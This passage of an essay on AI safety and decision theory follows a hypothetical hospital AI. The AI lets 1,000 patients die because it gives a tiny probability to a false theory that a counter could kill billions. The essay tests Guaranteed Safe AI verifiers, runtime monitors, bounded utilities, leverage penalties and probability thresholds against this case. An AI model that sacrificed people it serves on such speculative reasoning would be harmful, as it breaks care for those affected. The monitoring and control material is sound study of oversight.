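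Proofs of this kind also take a lot of skilled work. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) notes that people still disagree about whether such proofs are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects.

### How Guaranteed Safe AI would treat the false theory

In most of these cases the program was correct but something outside it was not. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to include the outside world in the proof. Their proposal has three parts:

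- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. People should be able to inspect it, and it is separate from whatever the AI itself believes.
- **A safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier**, which checks whether the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model. It may produce a complete proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that becomes more reliable with more computing power.

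The verifier's conclusion doesn't depend on how the AI chose its plan, so the AI can remain a black box. This is an advantage in the hospital. Suppose the specification allows a plan only if its chance of causing more than 100 deaths is at most one in 100,000. The AI proposes to keep the count low, which is certain to cause 1,000 deaths, and the verifier rejects the plan. The verifier approves a plan to let the count rise, because the register is only a counter in its world model.

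The protection comes from a second world model that does not contain the false theory. Engineers can write such a model by hand for a simple system, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that models of very complex systems will have to come from machine learning. Their co-author Yoshua Bengio favours learning a probability distribution over theories from data. If this distribution starts from a prior like the hospital AI's, it will give the false theory about the same probability as the AI does, roughly one in a million.

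In that case, letting the count rise has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people. The verifier still approves it, because that chance is below the limit of one in 100,000 and the specification ignores how far deaths exceed 100. If the limit were one in ten million, the verifier would reject both plans and the hospital would have no approved way to proceed.

A specification based on expected value would give a worse result. If it allowed up to 2,000 expected deaths, the verifier would reject letting the count rise, which has 7,600 expected deaths, and approve keeping the count low. The hospital would then have a mathematical certificate of safety for a plan that kills 1,000 people. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications with no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, because they want the AI to be able to satisfy the specification completely and stop optimising.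 Their rule allows this specification, because expected deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive.

Under the proposal, world models should also be conservative, meaning that they allow for everything that might happen. Where people's behaviour is hard to predict, for example, the model may list possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the plan must then be safe for every one. If engineers treated the register this way and included mass death among its possible effects, the verifier would have to reject any plan that let the count pass the mark. The theory would then have even more influence than in the AI's own calculation, where its low probability reduces its weight. To avoid this, engineers have to use their knowledge of how counters work to exclude the effect.

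Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building the world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. With a trained black-box simulator, nobody could look for the clause about the register. In a higher-ranked method, a machine generates many causal models, and people check that it assigns enough probability to models made by scientists. The hospital AI would pass that test despite containing the false theory, because it assigns almost all its probability to the true one. If experts audited every causal model, they could find the clause and delete it. A model derived from the laws of physics would not contain the clause at all, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that building and verifying one would take immense computing power.

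The highest level has no world model, and its specification must hold in every possible world, including the one in which the register kills people. So no proof could show that letting the count rise is safe.

The paper also considers what happens if the world model is sometimes wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n of being safe in reality. The risk therefore compounds with each step, as it does when an AI repeatedly rewrites itself. The formula can help people decide how long an AI may run before somebody checks it again. They have to estimate ε from experience with the model, because the proof assumes that the model is correct.

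### The dispute over provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the bolder claim in *Provably safe systems* that building AIs which provably satisfy human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task). They argue that an AGI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, and that if engineers can model physical, digital and social systems precisely, they can define guardrails that limit which actions are possible. Engineers could then require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a safety proof with each recommendation.

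This arrangement is attractive because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues say a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people would have to trust those lines but not the AI that found the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect progress in automated theorem proving to make such proofs routine. They also distinguish between a world where AGI turns out to be safe and one where people have very good reason to be confident that it is. The talk *Provably Safe AI* concludes that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

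Engineering history gives the idea some support. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory. But the theory had to be right about the loads on real bridges, as well as mathematically sound.

Critics of provable safety focus on this connection with reality. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by one of the proposal's co-authors, quotes Andrew Dickson, who argues that the proofs will concern only simplified and uncertain representations of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that its software contained no internal design errors, but they had no guarantee that it would land successfully, or even that a defective transistor would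 not stop the software. Dickson adds that a model needs detailed data about the world's initial state, and that any guarantees are likely to cover only short periods.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One application Dalrymple and colleagues suggest is an AI that checks whether a DNA sequence could be used to cause harm. Hatfield-Dodds compares what this would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

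A proof based on current physics could also lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories, as Goertzel points out in a passage that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes. Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably answer that current theories seem completely accurate within certain limits, and that the specification can require the AI to stay within them. But they concede that an AI could not work out whether a molecule is poisonous from even a perfect theory of physics, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

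The essay replies to Dickson that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without anyone knowing what the temperature will be, and it needs less information about starting conditions. The essay's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to simulate, but adding three imaginary springs made the model good enough for the robot to beat most people. The essay acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on this model's errors.

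Dickson also thought that the proposal's supporters expected proofs of a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal does not rely on a zero failure rate, because the specification can allow some probability of harm. This answers the complaint about certainty, but a proof that failures are rarer than one in a million still depends on the model used to calculate that figure.

The reply about accuracy works quite well for the register. Engineers would only need to show that a high count causes at most ten deaths, because the AI would not let 1,000 patients die to save ten. But to show even this, they would have to rely on what they know about counters, which is also how they know the false theory is false.

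People are much harder to model than counters. In the discussion under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter asks how anybody could produce such a conservative model of human psychology. If the model includes every possible response to a message, some of those responses will end in disaster, and the verifier will reject every message. If the model leaves those responses out, the proof relies on somebody's judgement about how people behave.

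Another commenter under the same essay calls it "risible" to expect useful conservative models. The commenter likes the proposal to monitor the AI while it runs, in case events depart from the world model, but thinks monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second complaint seems mistaken to me, because these guarantees have conditions and it makes sense to check whether those conditions still hold.

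The best argument for the proposal is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and this one requires engineers to write them down. A clause that connects a register to 8 billion deaths would look absurd to anyone who read it in a list of assumptions, but people might never notice the same belief in a neural network's weights.

The proposal's main test so far has been Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its original plan, as Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in fields where safety is critical. The programme changed direction in November 2025 because, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier AI had advanced so quickly that improving the mathematical tools made more sense than paying for specialised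 AI systems to use them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose workflow has been cancelled.

The programme now concentrates on the tools and on cybersecurity, and ARIA (2026) reported that Dalrymple had handed over its leadership to Nora Ammann. ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, so the change of focus is not an admission that the critics were right. But cybersecurity suits formal proof unusually well, because much of what engineers need to model is itself software. The new programme will therefore provide less evidence about whether anyone can write a reliable world model for a hospital.

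### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful proof may contain a mistake or depend on a false assumption. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include this possibility when estimating a risk. Let X be a disaster and S the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | S) × P(S) + P(X | not S) × P(not S)

A safety report usually gives only P(X | S), the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The total probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

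Making the report's figure smaller hardly helps. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. If the other two numbers in the example stayed the same, the total would still be about one in a million. This illustration is not an estimate of the collider's danger, but it shows why a tiny calculated risk provides little reassurance unless the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it is almost as small.

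A friendliness proof might put the probability of disaster at zero, provided the proof and its assumptions are sound. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the proof or an assumption is wrong, and a 10 per cent chance that such an error would cause disaster, the total risk is one in 1,000. Karnofsky put the risk above 90 per cent even after 100 experts had checked the argument. If disaster can happen only when the argument is flawed, his figure implies that a flaw is more than 90 per cent likely.

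Ord and colleagues use retracted papers to estimate how common serious flaws are. In a large database of biomedical research, journals had retracted about one paper in 16,000. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. These figures are well below Karnofsky's, but they are a lower limit, because many flawed papers escape notice or don't need retracting. They also come from an established science, whereas nobody has experience of proving an AI friendly.

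The paper divides possible flaws into three kinds, so that P(S) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C), where T means that the background theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculation is correct. If these probabilities are 0.99, 0.9 and 0.95, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 15 per cent. If a computer checks every step and raises P(C) to 0.9999, the chance falls only to about 11 per cent. The false theory about the register is a flaw in the model, so a better check of the calculation would not remove it.

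The formula that makes designers cautious about a proof can also make an AI too cautious about the register. Suppose engineers argue that the register is harmless, with a one-in-1,000 chance that they are wrong and a one-in-1,000 chance of mass death if they are. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is 8,000 expected deaths, enough to make an expected-value maximiser sacrifice the 1,000 patients. The engineers might equally be wrong in believing that a low count is harmless, and the formula does not determine which error is more dangerous.

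Ord and colleagues recommend looking for a second, independent argument. If it also has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, both arguments fail in only one case in a million. With the same one-in-1,000 chance of mass death when both fail, expected deaths drop from 8,000 to eight, and the hospital can treat its patients. Two friendliness proofs that use the same world model would not reduce the risk this way, because one false assumption could make both fail.

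### Tests that are not proofs

Fonseca and colleagues used what they had learned to build a set of testing tools called PK, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. PK tests only the places where the verified code meets the rest of the system. For example, it delivers messages twice or in the wrong order, interrupts file writes and produces false error reports. Designers of the hospital AI could similarly feed the AI faulty sensor readings and unusual combinations of values in a simulation, and see which of its decisions changed.

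PK also includes negative testing, in which a tool deliberately damages a program and reruns the verification. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be incomplete, as it was when IronFleet passed without its safeguard against repeated requests. The designers of a friendly AI could plant a false theory in its world model and try to prove their theorem again. If the theorem required only that the AI maximise expected value under its own beliefs, the proof would still succeed, and the designers would know that their definition of friendliness did not exclude the register case.

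Once the AI is running, a monitor can compare its observations with the verifier's world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if the two disagree, the AI should hand over to a simpler backup system, since switching the AI off may be unsafe, as with the controller of a moving car. A monitor would catch many errors in a model of a hospital, but not the false theory while the count stays low.

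Designers could look for such theories by changing the AI's prior slightly and repeating its decisions. A decision that changes when the false theory becomes three bits longer, as it does with k = 20 and 8 billion lives at stake, needs further checking. But if the theory predicts 10^16 deaths, designers would have to add 24 bits before the decision changed, so if they tried only small changes, they would judge the decision reliable.

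## Limiting the stakes or discounting the improbable

Designers who cannot find every false theory could limit how much influence an improbable one has. They could stop the AI counting deaths beyond some number, or make it give less weight to small probabilities. Either change would be a repair only if the AI is wrong to follow the theory. The AI accepts 1,000 certain deaths to avoid a small chance of many more, and there are serious arguments for that choice.

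### Reckless or timid

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal because it multiplies the years by ten and makes them only 0.1 per cent less likely. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket worth 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working. It fails, and the person dies that night.

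The story suggests three properties that a theory of the value of gambles might have:

- A timid theory sometimes refuses a slight fall in the probability of a payoff, however much larger the payoff becomes.
- For any certain payoff and any probability above zero, a reckless theory prefers some larger finite payoff with that probability.
- A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

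All three are unattractive, but every theory must have at least one of them. The argument goes like this:

1. Start with a payoff that is certain.
2. If the theory is not timid, some larger payoff makes up for a slight fall in probability. Swap the first payoff for that gamble.
3. Keep swapping. A finite number of slight falls can bring the probability down to any level above zero.
4. If the theory is transitive, it ranks the last gamble above the certain payoff, so it is reckless.

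The same argument works for bad outcomes such as deaths. On a negatively reckless theory, a certain loss is better than an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently larger one. The hospital AI follows such a theory. On a negatively timid theory, any increase in the number of deaths is sometimes acceptable in return for making them slightly less likely.

Timidity has odd results, though it may sound like ordinary caution. Suppose that a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. Engineers can change the machine to save 10,000, but one time in a hundred it will malfunction and save only 999. This seems a clear improvement. A second change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a malfunction to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10^1,003 people with probability 0.099 and nobody otherwise. A timid theory cannot rank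 this above the original raffle, so anyone who holds one must reject one of the improvements or give up transitivity.

Beckstead and Thomas mostly set non-transitive theories aside, though they think the paradox is a fair reason to take them more seriously. Such a theory would be awkward to build into an AI. If the AI preferred each of the devil's tickets to the one before, but also preferred the first ticket to the last, it would always prefer some other ticket to the one it held.

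The paradox doesn't settle what to do about the register. Under a reckless theory, an improbable disaster outweighs the patients' lives if it is large enough, but it may have to kill more than 8 billion people. Suppose a rule squares the probability of a disaster before multiplying it by the number of deaths. With k = 20 and N = 8 billion, the result is 0.007, so an AI using this rule treats its patients, as it does with k = 40 and N = 10^16. The rule is still reckless, because with k = 40 and N = 10^28 the result is about 8,300 and the patients die.

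### The case for fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defends almost the same view as recklessness, under the name fanaticism. Fanaticism holds that any sure good is worse than a chance of some large enough good, however small the chance. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that are certain to save one person from malaria or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. According to expected value theory, the donor should fund it even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

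Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong to him too, but he distrusts intuitions about tiny probabilities because people often misjudge even a probability of 1 per cent. Jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. Many people regard an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk.

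The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value gives good results on average only over a very large number of decisions, more than anyone lives long enough to make. Wilkinson answers that this may be a good reason for caution about one's own life, but that countless agents together determine how well the world goes, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their improbable gambles will succeed.

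This answer gives little support to the hospital AI. Ten thousand hospitals could run the same AI, but if the theory is about every register of this type, it is false in all of them, and sacrificing patients in each would save nobody. The policy would be worthwhile only across many unrelated theories, and only if about one in a million of those with k = 20 were true. Nobody has evidence that a complexity prior is that accurate.

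Wilkinson argues for fanaticism mostly from what people have to accept if they reject it. He begins with an argument like the devil's swaps, but concedes that an opponent might reject one swap without accepting anything very implausible. He thinks other consequences of rejecting fanaticism are much worse. For example, opponents may have to refuse to rank one gamble above another even though they know they would rank it higher if they learned more. Further problems depend on how the opponent avoids fanaticism, and several of them affect the remedies for the hospital AI.

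Wilkinson takes the probabilities as given, either as the agent's own degrees of confidence or as what the evidence supports. A fanatic could therefore agree with him and still criticise the AI. The AI derives its one-in-a-million probability of mass death from the length of a clause in its programming language, and a fanatic need not think that probability is reasonable.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, responds to the paradox by questioning the need for a general theory. He regards formal decision theory as a tool that breaks when values are huge, and thinks it is not irrational for people to decide without it, as they have for most of history. This is reasonable for a person who has other ways of deciding, but an AI built to maximise expected value has none unless its designers supply one.

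### Whether preferences can stay consistent

Fanaticism has problems of its own. Paul Christiano has proved that an agent with unbounded utilities cannot satisfy some very modest conditions on its preferences. De Blanc's theorems concern expected utility, so an agent might escape them by using another decision rule, but Christiano's result also covers agents that use other rules.

Consider a gamble that saves one person with probability 1/2, three people with probability 1/4, nine with probability 1/8, and so on. Suppose the agent thinks each prize is worse than an even chance of the next one, so it would rather take a 50 per cent chance of saving three people than save one for certain. Suppose also that replacing a gamble's prizes with better ones always improves it.

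If we replace every prize with an even chance of the next, each replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble should be better. It saves three people with probability 1/4, nine with probability 1/8, and so on, as before. But it has a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody, where the old gamble had the same chance of saving one person. The new gamble is therefore also worse, which is a contradiction.

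Beckstead and Thomas find a similar problem for all reckless theories. Such a theory allows a gamble that is better than every possible prize it offers. A person with two such independent gambles would want to exchange the result of the first, whatever it was, for the second gamble, even though the two are equally good before either result is known.

One way out is to deny that an agent could ever face a gamble with infinitely many prizes, but an agent with a complexity prior seems to face one whenever it considers the size of the universe. A universe with 3↑↑↑3 people may take only 1,000 more bits to describe than ours, and there are always larger ones with short descriptions. To rule out such gambles, the agent might have to give up its own beliefs about how large the universe could be.

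Reckless agents also have trouble with infinite stakes. A reckless agent will give up any certain finite payoff for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough finite one. An infinite payoff with the same probability is better still, so the agent will give up any finite good for a chance of it. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly everything on a search for infinite value. It grows more confident that the search will fail, but continues because it is never completely certain. If the hospital AI could represent infinitely many deaths, it would similarly ignore both its patients and the 8 billion.

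### A limit on the number of deaths that count

A bounded utility function avoids these problems because it limits how much better or worse one outcome can be than another. Suppose the designers tell the hospital AI to count deaths in full up to 10 billion and to ignore any beyond that. With k = 40 and N = 10^16, it treats the disaster as 10 billion deaths. Dividing by 2^40 gives about 0.009 expected deaths instead of 9,095, so the AI treats its patients.

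With k = 20 and N = 8 billion, the threatened deaths are all below the limit, so the AI still sacrifices its patients. A smooth limit, under which each death counts slightly less than the one before, makes little difference. If D deaths have a disvalue of L × (1 − e^(−D/L)) and L is 10 billion, then 8 billion deaths count as about 5.5 billion. The AI still expects the equivalent of about 5,250 deaths if the count rises.

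To save the patients in this case, the designers would have to lower the simple limit to about 1,000 × 2^20, or 1.05 billion deaths. The AI would then treat the death of everyone alive as no worse than the death of one person in eight. If the false theory were only 10 bits longer than the true one, the limit would have to be about a million deaths, and the AI would treat human extinction as no worse than an epidemic that killed a million people.

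A limit also makes the AI's choices depend on scale. Wilkinson thinks that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when all the values in both are multiplied by the same number. The AI with a limit of 10 billion breaks this rule. At k = 20, it will let one patient die to protect 8 million people, because it expects 7.6 deaths otherwise. It will not let a million patients die to protect 8 trillion people, even though both numbers are a million times larger, because it counts the 8 trillion as 10 billion, which gives only about 9,500 expected deaths.

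Near the limit, the AI takes extreme risks. Suppose it can choose between two plans, and a fair coin determines how many people die under each. Under the first, 10 billion people die on heads and 1,000 on tails. Under the second, 10^16 die on heads and 999 on tails. The AI chooses the second plan to save one person if the coin lands tails, because the additional deaths on heads do not count. Beckstead and Thomas describe a mirror-image case with years of happy life, and think this kind of risk-seeking about disasters makes negative timidity especially implausible.

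The designers also have to decide which deaths count toward the limit. Roughly 100 billion people have already died, so if the AI counts them all, it has passed the limit and has no reason to save anyone. If it starts counting today, with about 60 million people dying each year, it will reach the limit in about 170 years. Wilkinson calls the general problem the Egyptology objection, since whether to help someone now could depend on how many people suffered in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas raise the same objection about events in distant galaxies. The AI could instead count only the deaths that each decision affects, but then a plan's value would depend on whether it was treated as one decision or several.

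A bounded agent can even become preoccupied with improbable theories. Suppose the AI is almost certain that a war it cannot stop will kill 10 billion people. If the war happens, nothing the AI does for its patients matters. It will therefore prefer an action that saves one patient if there is no war, a one-in-a-billion chance, to an action that saves 1,000 patients if there is. Beckstead and Thomas give a milder example, in which people in a utopia neglect modest benefits for everyone to do something that would help a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about the past is true.

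Designers who are unsure whether to impose a limit may lose its protection. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that divides its confidence between several moral theories, maximises expected utility, and prefers one option to another whenever every theory ranks it at least as high and some theory ranks it higher. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that the agent's overall utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of these is unbounded, so is the sum. Suppose the designers give a weight of 99 per cent to the limit of 10 billion and 1 per cent to having no limit. With k = 40, the AI treats its patients when N is 10^16, because it expects the equivalent of only 91 deaths. When N is 10^18, it expects about 9,100 and lets the patients die. The designers could avoid this by telling the AI to follow only the moral theory they find most probable.

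Vipul Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail* objects more generally that bounding utility adjusts the utility function to suit the decision theory, when the decision theory ought to work for whatever the agent values. This objection seems less worrying for designers who can choose the utility function. They have more reason to worry that a bound gives no protection when the prior makes an imaginary disaster probable, as in Leike and Hutter's example of an agent that fears hell.

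### A penalty for leverage

The leverage penalty divides a theory's probability by the number of people one agent could affect if the theory were true, without changing the value placed on lives. Yudkowsky credits the idea to the economist Robin Hanson. Only about one person in N can control the fate of N people, so anyone who seems to be in that position should start out doubting it.

The penalty grows as fast as the stakes, so the two cancel. With k = 20 and N = 8 billion, the false theory's probability falls from 2^-20 to 2^-20 divided by 8 billion. Multiplying by 8 billion deaths gives 2^-20 expected deaths, or about a millionth of a death. With k = 40 and N = 10^16, the result is an even smaller 2^-40. The AI treats its patients in both cases, and no larger number of deaths would change its decision.

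Suppose the AI takes on more work, until it runs the water, power and hospitals on which everyone alive depends. At first it should doubt that it has so much influence, but about 33 bits of evidence are enough to offset a prior probability of one in 8 billion. Ten independent records, each ten times more likely if billions of people depend on the AI, raise the odds by a factor of 10 billion. The AI will soon have thousands of such records.

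The AI can now affect 8 billion people under the true theory as well as the false one, so the leverage penalty applies to both. The false theory is again 2^-20 times as probable as the true one. The AI expects about 7,600 deaths if the count rises, so it lets the patients die. The leverage penalty therefore fails in the case with 8 billion lives for an AI with this much responsibility.

The penalty still works in the other case. A theory on which the AI can affect 10^16 people is penalised over a million times more than the true theory, so the expected deaths come to only 0.007. This protection would also disappear if the AI had good evidence that its decisions affected 10^16 future people.

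Designers might reply that each route of influence should have its own penalty, because the AI has evidence of influence through water and power but not through the register. Hanson's argument doesn't support this, because it concerns how few people can be in a powerful position, and the AI is already in one. The designers could count variables instead. If at most one in 10 million variables in a world model could kill everyone, the AI should start by giving an arbitrary variable at most that probability of being able to do so. It would then expect no more than 800 deaths and would treat its patients. But this reasoning relies on knowledge about variables, and it would apply even if the AI had no unusual power over people.

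The penalty can also make two observers disagree for no good reason. An engineer watching the AI has the same evidence about the register but no power over it. If the penalty applies only to the agent with the power, the engineer thinks the false theory is 8 billion times more likely than the AI does. Applying the penalty to everyone who considers the theory would be more sensible, but the penalty then becomes a general claim that such powerful positions are rare.

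Counting people also doesn't cover every kind of large stake. Suppose that, if the false theory were true, a high count would make 1,000 people suffer for so long that each case is as bad as a trillion deaths. The total is equivalent to 10^15 deaths, but the penalty is only a factor of 1,000. At k = 20, the AI expects the equivalent of about 950,000 deaths if the count rises, so it gives in. The designers would have to penalise the amount of experience at stake as well as the number of people.

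Yudkowsky's main objection in *Pascal's Muggle* is that a severe enough penalty makes an agent ignore overwhelming evidence. In his story, the mugger claims to have power over an enormous number of lives and shows he is no ordinary stranger by opening a hole in the sky edged with blue fire. An agent that began with a probability of one in 3↑↑↑3 still refuses to pay five dollars. The number of bits of evidence it would need is itself an enormous tower of exponents, more than anyone could live long enough to receive.

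A single observation could provide that much evidence if it were almost impossible on every other theory. But a camera may be faulty or an observer may be hallucinating. If the chance of seeing a burning hole in the sky for one of these reasons is one in 10^20, seeing one cannot multiply the odds in the mugger's favour by more than 10^20.

Yudkowsky suggested that an AI in this position should reconsider the prior that led it to call the event impossible. This is sensible, but nobody has specified when an AI should do so, and an AI that abandons its prior may also lose the protection of the penalty. The objection is less serious for ordinary disasters. An AI that starts with a probability of one in 8 billion that it can stop a deadly virus needs only 33 bits of evidence, which laboratory tests could provide.

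Some people also object that adopting the penalty means choosing beliefs for their convenient consequences. Its defenders can answer that a preference for simple theories also comes before any evidence, and that nobody could learn from experience without such a preference. The comparison is partly fair, but favouring simple theories has a long record of producing good predictions, while the leverage penalty has hardly been tested on cases like the register.

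### Ignoring very small probabilities

In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Suppose the hospital AI ignores everything with a probability below 10^-9. With k = 40, the false theory's probability is about 9 × 10^-13, so the AI ignores it and treats its patients. With k = 20, the probability is about 9.5 × 10^-7, nearly a thousand times the threshold, so the AI doesn't ignore the theory and the patients die.

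These results depend on how the AI divides up its hypotheses. The theory with k = 20 does not have to name one mark for the register. If the AI splits it equally into 1,000 theories with different marks, each has a probability of 9.5 × 10^-10, so the AI ignores them all and treats its patients. Combining theories has the opposite effect. Suppose there are 2,000 registers, each with its own k = 40 theory on which a high count kills 10^16 people. If the AI combines these theories into one hypothesis, that some register will kill 10^16 people, the probability is 1.8 × 10^-9. The AI now expects 18 million deaths unless it keeps all the counts low.

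Every outcome is improbable if it is described in enough detail. A group of 1,000 patients can recover in so many slightly different ways that each has a probability below 10^-9, and an AI that ignored them all would have no outcomes left to compare.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by applying the threshold to values instead of descriptions. Their version, tail discounting, orders an action's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the worst 10^-9 and the best 10^-9 of the probability, except to break ties. Splitting the theory into 1,000 versions no longer matters, because they all predict 8 billion deaths and so stay together at the bad end. Their combined probability is 9.5 × 10^-7, so the AI ignores the first 10^-9 and counts the rest. The repaired rule therefore gives a definite but wrong answer in the case with k = 20.

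It also leaves a sudden change at the threshold. If a theory puts 10^16 lives at stake and is 29 bits longer than the truth, its probability is about 1.9 × 10^-9. The AI subtracts 10^-9 from this probability and acts on the remainder, which amounts to about 8.6 million expected deaths. If the theory were one bit longer, the AI would ignore it completely. Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism who keep their choices independent of scale must accept a similar jump between two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, where no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. Since real agents cannot calculate probabilities exactly, they may often be unable to tell which side of the jump they are on.

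Raising the threshold to 10^-6 would save the patients in both cases, but the AI would then ignore real dangers. Suppose it makes a million decisions, each with an independent chance of nine in 10 million of killing everyone. It would ignore each risk, but together they have a 59 per cent chance of killing everyone.

The philosopher Nick Smith argues for having some threshold. Agents have limited time and computing power, so their decision rules have to tolerate imprecision. If an agent may ignore an outcome with probability zero, it should also be free to ignore one with probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that this rule for small probabilities would need the same tolerance, so the agent could ignore slightly larger probabilities too and, by repeating the step, everything. He adds that Smith seems to prefer a version that ignores nothing when there are only finitely many outcomes.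 That version would not help the hospital AI choose between two theories.

Razdan proposes that an AI ignore any hypothesis below a threshold, set at the probability that its own reasoning or perception has completely failed. However strong the evidence for such a hypothesis seemed, a failure would remain the more probable explanation. Engineers could estimate the chance of failure from the reliability of the AI's components. Razdan suggests that it might be 10^-10 or less for a well-designed system.

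At 10^-10, this threshold again blocks the case with k = 40 but not the one with k = 20. Strangely, making the AI more reliable under this threshold also brings back theories it used to ignore. Razdan recommends groups of independent AIs, since a majority will rarely fail together. With three AIs that each fail with probability 10^-10, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10^-20. The group would then have to consider the theory with k = 40 and would let the patients die.

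The argument from malfunction explains why an AI should distrust a sudden proof that the register is deadly, but not why it may ignore that possibility when no such proof has appeared. Razdan is mainly concerned with deceivers who promise absurd rewards, and a threshold would make many of those promises worthless. For rare but serious dangers such as a nuclear meltdown, he suggests a separate safety analysis with a different threshold, so someone would still have to decide which dangers deserve separate analysis.

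### Treating the calculation as a rough estimate

Karnofsky proposed another approach in 2011, when GiveWell was comparing charities. Someone who calculates that a donation will do enormous good has usually multiplied several guesses together. Karnofsky thought people should treat the result as a noisy measurement and combine it with what they already know about how much good such actions do.

In the simplest version, the effects of similar past actions follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of s. The new estimate, X, has an error with a standard deviation of e. Bayes' rule then gives an adjusted estimate of X × s² ÷ (s² + e²), which stays close to X when e is much smaller than s and approaches zero as e grows.

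Suppose decisions about hospital counters usually change the number of deaths by about 10 in either direction, so s = 10. The AI calculates that keeping the count low prevents 7,629 deaths, but this figure is so speculative that its error may be as large as the figure itself. The adjustment reduces it to about 0.013 deaths. The estimate that 1,000 patients will die is far more reliable. If its error is about one death, the adjustment reduces it only to 990, and the AI treats its patients.

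The case with 10^16 lives has a higher rough estimate, 9,095 deaths, but a lower adjusted one, about 0.011. If the error grows in proportion to the estimate, a larger estimate counts for less beyond a certain point. This result is attractive and matches how sensible people react to extravagant promises.

The method is harder to apply to an AI that already uses Bayes' rule. The hospital AI's figure of 7,629 came from its prior, so that prior won't correct it. To follow Karnofsky, the designers would have to replace the complexity prior with one that makes large effects very improbable, and the results would depend on the new prior's shape. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 gives the death of 8 billion people a probability below 1 in 10^(10^17). An AI with that prior would dismiss even strong evidence of such a disaster, like the victim who ignores the burning hole in the sky.

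Karnofsky also suggested a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the effect and makes very large effects much less improbable. If the typical effect is 10 deaths and one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the probability of 8 billion or more deaths is about 3 × 10^-19. This is small enough to save the patients, but about 62 bits of evidence could overcome it.

Such a prior would block both cases and still let the AI learn about real disasters. None of the simpler penalties does both for an AI that billions of people depend on. But the prior works by assuming that decisions about counters have small effects. If designers used the same curve for decisions about viruses or power stations, the AI would be slow to recognise a real danger. They would need a separate curve for each kind of decision, and the AI would have to guess which curve applied to a new kind.

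### Requiring only what dominates

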